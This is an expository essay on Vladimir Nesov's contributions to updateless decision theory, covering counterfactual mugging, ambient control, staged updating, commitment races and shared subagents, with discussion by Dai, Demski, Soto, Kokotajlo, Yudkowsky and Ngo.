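# Vladimir Nesov's later comments on updatelessness, commitment races and acausal reasoning

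## Nesov's decision theory of 2009 to 2011

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a proposal about how a rational agent should choose when other agents can predict its choices. Under UDT, the agent should pick the plan that looked best before it observed anything and carry it out, even if its observations now make one step look like a loss. The idea was developed in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, wrote the theory down that August. Vladimir Nesov had already posted the thought experiment that people still use to explain it.

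Nesov has written on LessWrong since 2009, and in his first years there he helped develop UDT from a suggestion into a more mathematical theory. He now writes mostly about the computing power used for large AI models, as in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, though *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies* includes some 2025 remarks on commitment and bargaining.

A few terms first. In the textbook account an agent *updates*: when it learns something, it drops the possibilities that the new fact rules out, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. A *policy* is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions, so an agent that chooses a policy decides in advance what it will do in every case. For most problems the two methods agree. If the payoff after each observation o depends only on what the agent does after o, the value of a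 policy π is a sum with a separate term for each observation:

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) · E[U | o, π(o)]

The agent maximises the sum by maximising each term, as an updating agent does. This method can fail when someone can predict the agent, because the payoff after one observation can then depend on what the agent would have done after a different one.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov described a case of this kind in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a stock character in such puzzles who never lies and predicts people correctly, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails.

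Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Now take an agent that updates. It has seen tails, so it gives heads a probability of zero, and the $10,000 drops out of its sums. What remains is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. It refuses, and because Omega can foresee this, the same agent would have got nothing on heads either.

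Such an agent would have wanted to commit to paying in advance. Nesov considers a contract with a third party that costs you $1,000 if you fail to pay Omega, which would make paying the better choice, but in his story you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. A postscript rules out two other reasons to pay. Omega will never come back, so you have no reputation to build. And the coin lands tails in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, so there aren't many copies of you collecting the money elsewhere. Nesov then asks his readers whether paying is an example of "winning", the forum's word for what rationality ought to deliver.

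In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), another poster called counterfactual mugging the biggest hornet's nest they had seen on the site. One commenter defended paying by describing the other, equally likely meeting, in which Omega apologises and says it would have given you $10,000 but worked out that you would have refused to pay the $100. The commenter argued that you would then wish you were a payer, and that the only way to be one is to pay when Omega asks for the $100.

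The best objection in the thread involves No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about a third. Nesov answered that you commit to paying only in the exact situation he described. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because No-mega's reward depends on that exact situation too. Somebody else replied that a person who sees Omega has good reason to believe in Omega and hardly any to believe in No-mega. But an updateless agent can't use Omega's appearance as evidence. Its choice depends on how much weight its prior gave to Omega, to No-mega, and to a Metanomega who rewards payers and cancels No-mega out. The $4,950 therefore depends on a prior that favors Omega's offer over creatures that punish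 payers.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following either of the standard theories, causal or evidential decision theory, refuses to pay. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory by what it is evidence for. Once the coin has landed tails, paying has no benefit under either theory to offset the loss of $100.

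Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* contains a version of Nesov's puzzle, thought Nesov's version was cleaner because it needs one simulation instead of two and simply tells the agent how the coin fell. Dai credited Nesov with both the puzzle and the solution of not updating, and said that he himself had only understood what Nesov was talking about and explained it more clearly. He also advised Nesov to write longer posts.

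### Wei Dai's procedure

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai considers a decision from the point of view of a program, S. S receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. Returning a particular Y means, at the least, that every program that calls S with X gets that Y back, as does every program that instead calls a different routine that always agrees with S. Dai regards a physical universe as another program with S running somewhere inside it.

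The designer gives S a list of world programs P₁, P₂, … that it cares about, and a utility function U over their execution histories E₁, E₂, …. When X arrives, S goes through three steps:

1. For each candidate output Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways the world programs might run if S returned Y on input X.
2. It adds up the utilities of those histories, weighted by P_Y.
3. It returns the output Y* with the largest total:

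Y* = argmax_Y Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

S doesn't use Bayes' rule, and it never lowers the probability of a world program because of X. If a program never calls S with X and doesn't otherwise depend on the answer Y, it runs the same way whatever Y is, so S can ignore it when comparing outputs. This usually has the same effect as ruling the program out, but not in the mugging, where what happens on heads depends on the answer S would give on tails.

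Dai writes the mugging as a program in which S starts with $100. (He swaps heads and tails, but this report keeps Nesov's labelling.) If S gives the money on tails, the tails run ends with $0 and the heads run with $10,100, for an average of $5,050. If S keeps it, both runs end with $100. Giving therefore yields $4,950 more on average, which matches Nesov's figure.

His second example shows that ordinary learning still works in this theory. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and S earns points for accurate forecasts of each draw. Its best forecast for red is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, and 3/8 after two, as Bayes' rule gives. S finds these numbers by choosing, for each possible history of draws, the forecast that scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls might come. Much later, Nesov considered whether this is all the learning an agent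 needs.

This first version chooses an output for one input at a time. In February 2010 Dai replaced it with a version that chooses the whole policy at once, because two copies of S with different inputs could otherwise fail to coordinate. "UDT" now usually means the later version. Dai acknowledged a large gap in both versions. He left the source of P_Y as a black box, a "mathematical intuition subroutine", because nobody had a good theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. He also didn't know how to translate human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs.

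No signal passes between the heads world and the tails world, so the influence involved is usually called *acausal influence*, meaning that an agent's choice makes a difference through a computation that something else shares or depends on, and not through a chain of causes. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky sketches his own neighbouring theory, illustrates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both working out 123 × 456. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know at once what the one on Venus shows, before light could travel between them. Ordinary causes don't explain your inference, because you may already have known the initial state of both machines in full without knowing the product. Yudkowsky advises treating your own decision as the result of such a calculation and choosing as though you controlled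 that result everywhere the calculation runs. The example establishes only that the two results are correlated. It is a further step to say that an agent may regard the shared result as its own to choose, and people who refuse to pay Omega generally reject that step.

### Programs that take no parameters

Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), worked on the part that Dai had left in the black box. His example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to take a second box as well, which always holds $1,000. As a program it looks roughly like this:

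```
def world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

Here `agent()` returns 1 for one box and 2 for both. The predictor runs `agent2()`, which provably gives the same answer, though its code may look nothing like the agent's.

`world2()` takes no arguments. Once the code of the two agents is substituted in, its output is as fixed as the product of two numbers, so it is puzzling how `agent()` could control it. Nesov shows that treating the call to `agent()` as the only point of control fails. He rewrites the program as `world3(action)`, which receives the agent's action as an explicit parameter but still computes the prediction through `agent2()`. An agent that considers only the parameter holds the prediction constant, concludes that taking both boxes always brings in an extra $1,000, and so takes both and gets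 only $1,000. Nesov therefore recommends substituting in all the parameters, disregarding where they were inserted, and making the agent work out from scratch how the result depends on it.

The agent does this by looking for proofs. It doesn't know what it will decide, so it reasons about each case:

- Suppose `agent() == 1`. Then `agent2() == 1` as well, the opaque box holds $1,000,000, there is no extra, and `world2() == 1000000`.
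- Suppose `agent() == 2`. Then `agent2() == 2`, the opaque box is empty, the extra is $1,000, and `world2() == 1000`.

Nesov calls this pair of implications a "moral argument" for returning 1. The agent's program returns 1 when it finds the pair, and by doing so determines which of the two describes the actual output. This is what control over a constant means. The agent usually can't calculate the world program's output in advance, but it can make statements about its own decision true, and whatever follows from those statements is then true as well.

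Once the agent has returned 1, the second implication is true only because its premise is false. There is no consistent world in which this agent takes both boxes. Such a world looks possible to the agent because it can't prove otherwise while it is still deciding, and Nesov proposes that counterfactuals in general are only worlds that look possible in this way. But if the agent proved that it won't return 2, then "if I return 2, I get a billion dollars" would follow by logic alone, as would the same statement with any other amount. A reply in the comments suggests having the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take, so that a sound proof system can never produce such a proof.

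This model does not include observations. When a reader asked about them, Nesov suggested that the agent could return a program with parameters instead of a number, which amounts to returning a policy.

He named the scheme *ambient control* because the agent acts from no particular location, but from any point where facts about its decision have consequences. He credited Dai with the first scheme of the kind and Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, with an explicit proof-searching algorithm that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At first he seems to have thought that UDT was something narrower, but he later concluded that it is "secretly ambient control, expressed a notch less formally". The comment that says this is unsigned but almost certainly his, since it corrects the writer's own earlier account of "explicit updateless control". He had mistaken Dai's toy examples, where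 the calls to S are visible, for the whole theory, in which the mathematical intuition module searches for hidden dependence. Proof search makes that module explicit, but it works only where the agent can find the proofs, and one reader immediately pointed out that this won't be possible in complicated worlds.

### Strategies, moves and private knowledge

A remark from 2009, in the discussion of the Anthropic Trilemma, shows what Nesov thought updatelessness fundamentally was. The Trilemma is Yudkowsky's puzzle about what to expect when someone copies your mind. Yudkowsky had complained that he couldn't adopt UDT because it didn't tell him what he would see next and kept giving weight to 2 + 2 = 5. Dai answered that his own version didn't give weight to 2 + 2 = 5, because an agent should update on its internal calculations, though not on input from outside. He added that Nesov's version might,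 but Nesov hadn't worked it out.

Nesov replied that the world should use UDT, not you. The attribution is safe here because the next comment quotes him line by line and addresses him by name. He distinguished a strategy, which specifies how to answer every move and doesn't change as the moves come in, from a play of the game, which consists of the moves that actually occur. He called this distinction "the true origin of updatelessness". He suspected that people belong to plays, and that an AI that optimises the world on their behalf belongs to strategies. This concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky, who wanted something he could form expectations with, because Nesov was telling him that UDT isn't for that.

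Another comment from 2009 matters more for what came later, but its authorship is less certain. It is probably Nesov's, though surviving copies are unsigned and no reply addresses the writer by name. A reply refers to "your updateless decision theory", which narrows the candidates to Nesov and Dai. The comment's writer also puts off studying causal graphs until he has learned the basics of logic. That sounds like Nesov, who at about that time described himself elsewhere as in transition "from sputtering nonsense to thinking in math".

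The comment describes sending a perfect simulation of your mind away on a spaceship. While you and the simulation receive identical observations, you run the same computation, so your decision also determines what happens on the ship. You can even exchange information without breaking this link, provided that you both take it in at matching points. But the simulation can't reason from something only you have seen, so no conclusion you draw from it can determine what the simulation does: "You can't update on non-shared knowledge and retain ability to handle logical dependence."

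Nesov connects this with counterfactual mugging. The versions of you on heads and on tails share everything except one bit, which is how the coin landed. To act for both, you set that bit aside, choose a policy using the rest, and then put the bit back in to find what to do. This demands much less than forgetting everything you have ever observed. In a follow-up, Nesov compares refusing to update at all with a giant lookup table, which is correct in principle but useless as a design. He says that a decision theory "must update what it can" without letting its decisions depend on knowledge that doesn't belong to them.

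He didn't say how to divide knowledge up in this way. In another 2009 thread, someone proposed the name "Nesov-Dai decision theory", and a commenter, apparently Nesov, replied that an agent's decisions in different states of knowledge can coordinate only through their common algorithm and the logical links between those states. It then hardly matters that the decisions belong to one agent, and the problem becomes how agents of any kind can cooperate.

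## Updating versus learning: agents that choose to know less

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, imagines that Omega returns a week after you hand over the $100. It asks for another $100 and explains that this offer depends on the same coin toss as the last one. In the third week you ask how long this will go on, and Omega says forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have worked out what you do on tails and given you $10,000 for every week in which you paid.

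The updateless calculation is the same every week. Heads and tails are still equally likely under the prior, so a policy of paying for N weeks has an expected value of $4,950 × N, although it costs $100 × N in the actual world. After a hundred weeks you have lost $10,000, while the policy's expected value under the prior was $495,000. Demski assumes that money has linear value and discounts later weeks to keep the totals finite. Under those assumptions, the choice between paying forever and refusing forever has the same structure as the original choice, and UDT pays forever.

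He then replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, the same digit every week. The world that your payments are supposed to benefit is now contradictory rather than just unrealised. In 2010 Nesov had described counterfactuals as worlds that look possible to an agent that is still deciding. That gives some support to the first payment, if you don't yet know the digit. It is harder to see how it supports the five-hundredth, when you have had nearly ten years to calculate the digit.

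Demski's deeper worry is that UDT may not learn which problem it faces. The claim that UDT pays Omega assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior interferes. Suppose the prior gave a 50% chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. An agent with this prior refuses to pay Omega on Earth, however much evidence it has that it doesn't live in Lizard World. Dai's urn example showed an updateless agent learning from experience, but the prior there covered only the possible orders of ten balls. An agent that has to find out what kind of world it lives in needs a much broader prior, which can include worlds like Lizard World.

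One remedy Demski considers is a condition called Eventual Learning. Let P_t be the agent's beliefs after updating on everything observed up to time t. At time t the agent follows UDT, but from the older beliefs P_f(t), where f(t) lags behind t and grows without limit. If the lag is 52 weeks, the agent pays Omega 52 times on the same coin toss, loses $5,200, and then stops because the beliefs it plans from now include the result. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the same agent keeps paying because the latest toss is always too recent to be included in those beliefs.

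Demski doesn't endorse this as a law of rationality. He raises the obvious objection that UDT sacrifices money in one branch only when it has a good reason in another, and Eventual Learning makes the agent ignore good reasons once they are old. He replies that a "prior reason" is different from a "good reason". Suppose we were building an AI to act on humanity's prior, had narrowed that prior down to two candidates, and knew that the AI could find out which was right. We would want it to find out and drop the other one rather than compromise between the two forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse. This seems right to me about priors, but it doesn't determine how long the lag should be.

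### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on extending updatelessness to mathematical facts, argued in 2024 that no choice of lag captures every benefit. For example, learning whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd might help you in many situations, including some you can't foresee. But if you let your later decisions depend on the answer, your even-world self and your odd-world self will each look after only their own world, and you lose whatever you could have gained by having them cooperate. You face the same choice with every fact you haven't yet taken into account.

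Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't solve the problem, because the same problem arises for the procedure that decides. If that procedure depends on all the facts, the coordination is already lost, and if it doesn't, you are being updateless about them after all. He allows an exception where you can predict exactly when a fact will be useful, though usually you can't. For example, if the digit could only ever matter on a quiz show, you could commit to calculating it there, answering the host, and forgetting it again.

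An agent can take many positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing. With three facts p, q and r, it has eight possible commitments, one for each set of facts it might refuse to update on. An agent that refuses p and q is more updateless than one that refuses only p. An agent that refuses only p can't be ranked against one that refuses only q, because each uses a fact that the other ignores. Demski's lag picks out facts by their age, but an agent could equally well pick them by subject. A real agent can't list all the facts, so it has to adopt a rule for sorting them before it knows everything the rule will admit.

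Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of an agent that is afraid of information. For an updateless agent, he wrote, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted it to in that branch. It should never need to stay ignorant unless somebody punishes it specifically for knowing something. It can look up the digit of pi and still pay Omega, because it never accepted that it should do whatever is best in the branch where it finds itself.

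Soto agreed that the agent may learn the digit, and said that the "scared" agent was partly a caricature for lay readers. The trade-off he meant is whether the agent's later *actions* should depend on a fact. Such dependence can help the agent respond well, but it can also let another agent exploit it. The agent has to judge which is more likely from its prior, before it can check. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore settle on policies that clash, and Soto knew of no convincing argument that superintelligent agents would converge on compatible priors.

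I think Yudkowsky is right about ignorance, but his point doesn't help with the repeated mugging. The agent's past self wanted it to pay every week, so even though the agent has learned the digit in Yudkowsky's sense, it is still $100 × N poorer.

### Choosing whom to follow

Another view of this appears in a comment under *Decisions*, a post which argues that our ordinary picture of choice assumes a kind of free will that determinism rules out. Nesov apparently wrote this comment and a second one, on updating in stages, but surviving copies of both lack a name and a date, and no reply identifies the writer. The best evidence that he wrote them is their resemblance to a comment that is certainly his, in which he describes bounded computations that explain an agent's environment and are "known to have captured that information before they are carried out". Both unsigned comments depend on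 a similar idea, that you can have grounds for relying on a computation before you see its result.

Nesov begins the first comment by saying that updateless decisions are made by agents that know less. In UDT proper, how much the agent knows is fixed. It picks its policy from a position of maximal ignorance and then has nothing left to decide. But an agent that knows too little can't compute the best policy, and may not even be able to write one down. Its preferences may also become unclear when it forgets so much. So in practice the agent has to forget less than UDT requires, and it has to decide how much to forget.

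Nesov treats this as a choice between agents. Forgetting a fact turns you into a more ignorant agent, and which agent you become depends on which fact you forget. But you can instead keep your knowledge, work out what the ignorant agent would decide, and do that. Updateless choice then resembles *acausal trade*, in which parties who can't communicate each act on their reasoning about the other. The difference is that here you first have to pick your trading partner. Nesov suggests that the partner could be not only a past version of you but also a moral principle, or the knowledge you share with somebody else, provided that it takes the form of an agent that can make decisions.

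The proposal works only if you choose which agent to trust and follow based on what it is, rather than on what it decides. Suppose Omega's coin has landed tails and you are considering whether to follow a version of yourself that doesn't know this. If you first check what it recommends, see that it would cost you $100, and look for another adviser, you have updated on the coin indirectly.

This helps with the lizards, because an agent could follow a version of itself that has forgotten the coin toss but remembers everything it has learned about Earth, and that version has no reason to cater to Lizard World. UDT proper can't do this, because it reasons from a single starting point that includes neither. The repeated mugging is harder, because the version of the agent that doesn't know the digit still says to pay, even in week 500, and Nesov gives no rule for when to stop following it.

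In a follow-up he says that UDT can also forget too *little*. The agent you follow might not even know the laws of your universe, and instead of your original preferences it might have a version of them recast in a different picture of the world. But you would still need to endorse following it in advance, without looking at its policy. All the counterfactual versions of you that this agent can conceive of can then share it as their "updateless core", which keeps their actions coherent. A reader asked how much we should forget. The nearest thing to an answer in the thread is the test of advance endorsement, and its result depends on whatever standards you use when you endorse things.

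### Updating in stages

The second comment answers a note by Soto headed "Brain-dump on Updatelessness and real agents". The note proposes that real agents behave like a small agent, which thinks only briefly and recommends policies, paired with a big agent that carries them out. The small agent also learns, but much more slowly. It might recommend paying Omega for a long time before changing its mind, much as an agent with Demski's lag would. Soto believes any problem this arrangement can't solve is unsolvable in principle. Some people he had talked to still wanted the full benefits of both updating and not updating, which he calls impossible by definition.

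Nesov disagrees about what the conflict is. His example is Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent is more powerful than the predictor and can simulate it. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the second box always holds $1,000. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if it can establish that the agent would take only that box if the agent found it full.

An agent that starts by simulating the predictor learns what is in the opaque box. It then reasons that the contents are settled, and that taking both boxes earns an extra $1,000 either way. The predictor, though weak, can foresee this, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

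Now let the agent delay. It can already have the simulation's result stored somewhere, as long as it doesn't use it yet. First it chooses a response to each thing that the simulation might show:

| Policy | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, one box if empty | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | Empty | $0 |
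| Both if full, both if empty | Empty | $1,000 |

The agent chooses the second policy, which does as well as the first, or better if the predictor makes a mistake. Then it looks at the simulation's result, finds that the box is full, and takes only that box. If the result had been "empty", it would have taken both boxes and got $1,000. So the agent uses what it knows about the predictor, but only after deciding how to respond. Nesov points out that this turns Drescher's problem into the variant where both boxes are transparent.

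The choice between four policies is also short enough for the predictor to follow. This is why, in Nesov's phrase, a big agent "wants to do small agent reasoning". An agent might take one box, but only as the outcome of a calculation too long for the predictor to trace. The predictor then can't establish what the agent will do, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets nothing even though it was going to cooperate. Delaying the fact keeps the link between the predictor's action and the agent's response simple enough for the predictor to reason about.

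Nesov thinks that ordinary updating fails for another reason. One can think of UDT's policy as something that all possible versions of an agent consult, which lets the version that sees tails act for the benefit of the version that sees heads. An updateful agent that sees tails works out what is best given tails and "just stops listening to UDT policy". It refuses to pay regardless of the policy, so there is no longer any dependence for Omega to find, however much computing power Omega has. In the long calculation, the dependence exists and is only hard to see, so simpler reasoning can fix the problem, but it can't help an agent that ignores the policy.

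If this is right, knowledge itself does no harm, as Yudkowsky said. An agent can know how the coin landed and remain coordinated with its other selves, as long as its action still comes from the policy they share.

### Which facts to delay

Staging removes the trade-off in Drescher's problem, since the agent gets the million and can still use its information about the predictor. But Soto could accept this result without conceding much. He had already told Yudkowsky that an updateless agent may let its actions depend on a fact if it judges that dependence to be good using its prior, and "one box if full, both if empty" is such a dependence.

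The example also works because the agent already knows the rules, the payoffs and roughly what the predictor can work out at the first stage, and has only two possible results to plan for. Somebody has to decide that these facts belong in the first stage and the contents of the box in the second. If the first stage includes too little, the agent plans for lizards, and if it includes too much, the agent takes both boxes. The repeated mugging shows the same gap. An agent can put off using the digit of pi, choose the policy "pay if it went against me, collect if it didn't", and apply it every week for the rest of its life. For the agent to stop, the digit has to move into the first stage at some point, but staging gives no rule for when that should happen.

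Adding more stages won't settle this. In a related discussion someone, probably Soto, observed that extra layers between the part that selects policies and the part that executes them give more protection against harmful knowledge, but the selector then knows less and makes sillier decisions. You also can't plan for facts you have never conceived of, which Soto compares to planning a move in a board game and then discovering that the rules don't allow it. So I think staging reduces the trade-off, because many facts can be used late with no loss, but what remains of it still has to be faced when choosing which facts to delay.

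An agent might make that choice by asking whether it would want to change itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves some results about when updateless agents don't prefer to modify themselves. The simplest concerns the version of UDT that picks a whole policy at once, and assumes that a policy's value depends only on its outward behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then an equally valuable policy that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For Dai's first version of UDT, which picks one action at a time, the paper's most developed proof needs stronger assumptions, including that each self-modification changes a single entry in the policy.

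These theorems answer one part of the case for updatelessness, the critics' complaint that an updating agent would want to modify itself. They don't help much with choosing what to delay. The agent judges every modification by its own prior, so an agent that pays Omega forever would not want to modify itself, and neither would one that caters to lizards.

A variant of the mugging in the same paper is more useful here. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses first. The stakes are $10 and $100. Keep tails as the side on which Omega asks for money, and let p be the probability of tails that you infer from the practice tosses. What you should do depends on how Omega decides whether to reward you on heads:

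- Omega may consider only what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw. Paying is then worth 100(1 − p) − 10p, so you should pay if p is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above.
- Omega may instead reward you with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, taken across all the practice sequences you might have seen. A decision to pay after a given sequence then adds 50 − 10p, weighted by the probability of that sequence. This is always positive, so you should pay whatever you saw.

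In the first case the updateless agent learns from the practice tosses as an ordinary agent would, and in the second it ignores them. Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT acts as if it had updated on a piece of information exactly when Omega updates on that information in reasoning about you. This suggests that the first stage should contain the facts your counterpart takes as given when it reasons about you.

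The rule works for coins, but they say it isn't yet clear how to get the same behavior for digits of pi, partly because it isn't obvious what should count as an observation. They describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat that supplies a notion of observation, but add that several other problems remain. Coins avoid the question of what counts as an observation because a toss gives its result all at once. Your beliefs about a digit of pi may shift at any step of the calculation, so an agent that intends to delay using the digit also has to decide how much of the calculation to delay.

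## Commitment races and the shared subagent

Omega has no stake in the coin toss, and you can't change how it reasons about you. An agent with its own aims is harder to deal with, because it is also deciding which facts to take as given, and each of you would like your own choice to be one of the facts the other starts from. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, described the resulting contest in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

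His simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. He gives no payoffs, but these will do as an illustration, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B has to choose between −1 and −10, so it swerves and A gets 1. But B may throw out its own wheel without looking. Call the probability of this q, and assume that both drivers swerve if neither commits. Committing is then worth (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q to A, and waiting is worth −q, because A has to swerve if B has committed. So A should commit if q is below 1/10. B can make the same calculation, and if each driver thinks the other is unlikely to commit, they both throw out their wheels and crash.

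The trick works on a driver who is a *consequentialist* in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, meaning one who chooses only by expected consequences and ignores how the present incentives arose. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the others do.

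Kokotajlo uses "before" to mean earlier in *logical time*, the order in which agents work out facts about each other, rather than earlier by the clock. Suppose B is a simple program that won't start running until next year, but A can read its code today and see that it never swerves. A already has to plan on swerving. It comes second in logical time because it is good at predicting B. An agent can therefore lose bargaining power just by thinking carefully about its opponents.

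This is also why updatelessness makes the problem worse. An agent that goes updateless fixes its whole policy using the beliefs it has at that moment, which Kokotajlo compares to "making a bunch of commitments all at once". The policy will include making a demand if the agent believes that somebody will later simulate it and give in, and giving in if it believes that another agent has already committed to a demand. The agent would like to think for longer before fixing its policy, but while it thinks, it may learn of commitments it would rather not have known about. The pressure to commit early is greatest in acausal bargaining, where the agent can't bluff because others may base their decisions on what they can work out about its reasoning.

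In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end badly, two AIs each commit early to punishing bullies but have different ideas of what bullying is. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of its maximum, about $67 for A and $33 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $117, and each regards the other as a bully that it must punish.

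One commenter objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it. In a game of chicken, if both drivers put on blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself rather like a commitment, because the driver has decided to act on its prior whatever the other driver does, and others can still see that decision.

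Another suggestion was to make commitments conditional, with exceptions for whatever the agent might learn later. But working out the right exceptions takes time, and while thinking about them the agent may discover an opponent that will threaten it regardless of what it commits to. A cowardly agent will then add an exception that lets it give in to that opponent.

### Making greed unprofitable

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. He used the Ultimatum game, in which two players must agree on how to divide $10 or both get nothing. Suppose he thinks $5 is fair, and somebody demands $6. He agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demander expects slightly less than

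5/6 × $6 = $5

and would have done better to ask for $5. The same method works for any demand d above $5, if he agrees with a probability just under 5/d. A demand for $9 succeeds a little less than five times in nine. The probability doesn't depend on when the other player committed, so there is nothing to gain by committing sooner.

Once somebody has irrevocably demanded $6, Yudkowsky could take the remaining $4 for certain, as a narrow consequentialist would, but his rule gives him an expected $3.33. Kokotajlo agreed with most of Yudkowsky's reply but didn't think it removed the problem, since Yudkowsky wasn't reasoning as a consequentialist by Kokotajlo's definition. Kokotajlo worried that people might build AIs that do reason that way, because the standard theories of rational choice recommend it, or that an AI might get caught in a race before it learned anything better.

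Wei Dai was less confident that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into even an informal decision theory. He suggested that the solution might just be that everyone tries to win the races as cleverly as possible, or some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky, who had been describing properties that a solution should have, accepted that there was a basic structural issue he couldn't resolve.

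The difficulty in generalising appears even when the players are splitting $10. Someone in the discussion, probably Soto, pointed out that the other player can judge *your* idea of fairness in the same way. Suppose it sincerely thinks that it deserves $6 and you deserve $4. When you hold out for $5, it agrees with a probability just under 4/5, so you expect less than $4. Each player's rule makes the other's demand unprofitable, and quite often neither gets anything. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently smart agents to avoid giving each other any reason to be the more sophisticated player. His critic replied that this is already a view about fairness, and asked why most superintelligent agents should share it. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* compares clashes over fairness with those between updateless agents that start from different priors.

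Nothing confirms that Nesov took part in this discussion. Most surviving copies leave out the commenters' names, and no reply addresses him. He contributed later, in exchanges with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher.

### Following the same adviser

Ngo wondered whether the emphasis on time in UDT was a distraction. Suppose A and B would benefit from cooperating over a long series of actions, but each will have many chances to gain a little at the other's expense. They can't list all these chances in advance, so an agreement of the form "if you do X, I'll do Y" will have gaps. Ngo proposed that they instead agree that "if you follow the advice of Z, I will too". Z should be somebody both sides consider honest, neutral and competent. When an unforeseen chance to cheat comes up, Z will advise against taking it.

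A and B don't have to be in contact with Z, as long as both can work out what Z would say. If they can't communicate with each other, they need a Z that each can expect the other to pick, even if a less obvious person would give better advice. Two people of the same religion might choose its central figure. Ngo saw UDT as the special case in which A and B find their Z by forgetting things until neither knows whether it is A or B. For two branches of the same agent, Z is then their last common ancestor, such as the person who hasn't yet seen Omega's coin land.

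He also thought this would stop the races. He wrote that UDT is prone to them because it treats each party to a conflict as making its own commitments earlier in logical time, and that a symmetric commitment to follow Z removes the reason to race.

The surviving copies of the replies are unsigned. The best evidence that Nesov wrote them is that another participant credits him by name with the idea of deferring to a distant "algorithm-contract", and the next comment defends it as its author would. The other replies develop the same idea, but nothing independently confirms that he wrote them.

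### What Nesov proposed

In one exchange, Ngo imagined an agent that honors every commitment it would have made at any earlier time. An attacker could then choose among all its past selves, and would win if any of them had made a stupid commitment. Nesov answered that UDT doesn't make commitments in stages. A single idealised past self sets the whole policy and later versions of the agent only look up the part that applies to them, so an attacker has no series of younger, more gullible selves to choose from.

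This is correct about UDT as a theory, but it gives little protection to any agent someone could build. Nesov himself notes that the idealised past self doesn't physically exist. A real agent has to adopt its policy at some point, knowing only what it knows then, and Kokotajlo's race is about when that should be. Nesov also says UDT never got beyond agents with fixed preferences. Work on cooperation between agents with different values developed separately, mostly through the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he considers a synthesis of the two long overdue.

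He proposes to achieve such a synthesis through a *shared subagent*. A and B each build the same small computation, C, and let it influence what they do. C then runs in two places, and its decisions take effect in both. C should therefore think of itself as an algorithm, like the multiplication that Yudkowsky's two calculators share, rather than as a physical object. In UDT, C is the idealised common past of an agent's possible future selves. But C could also be Ngo's religious figure, or something quite unlike either A or B.

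Ngo asked how agreeing to follow somebody differs from choosing an action while considering how the other side's action is likely to correlate with it. As a possible answer, he suggested that it may be much easier to reason about correlations between two high-level commitments than between two long series of moves. Nesov replied that an agent that can commit can choose which program to become, as well as which action to take, and that program can then reason about the other side's program.

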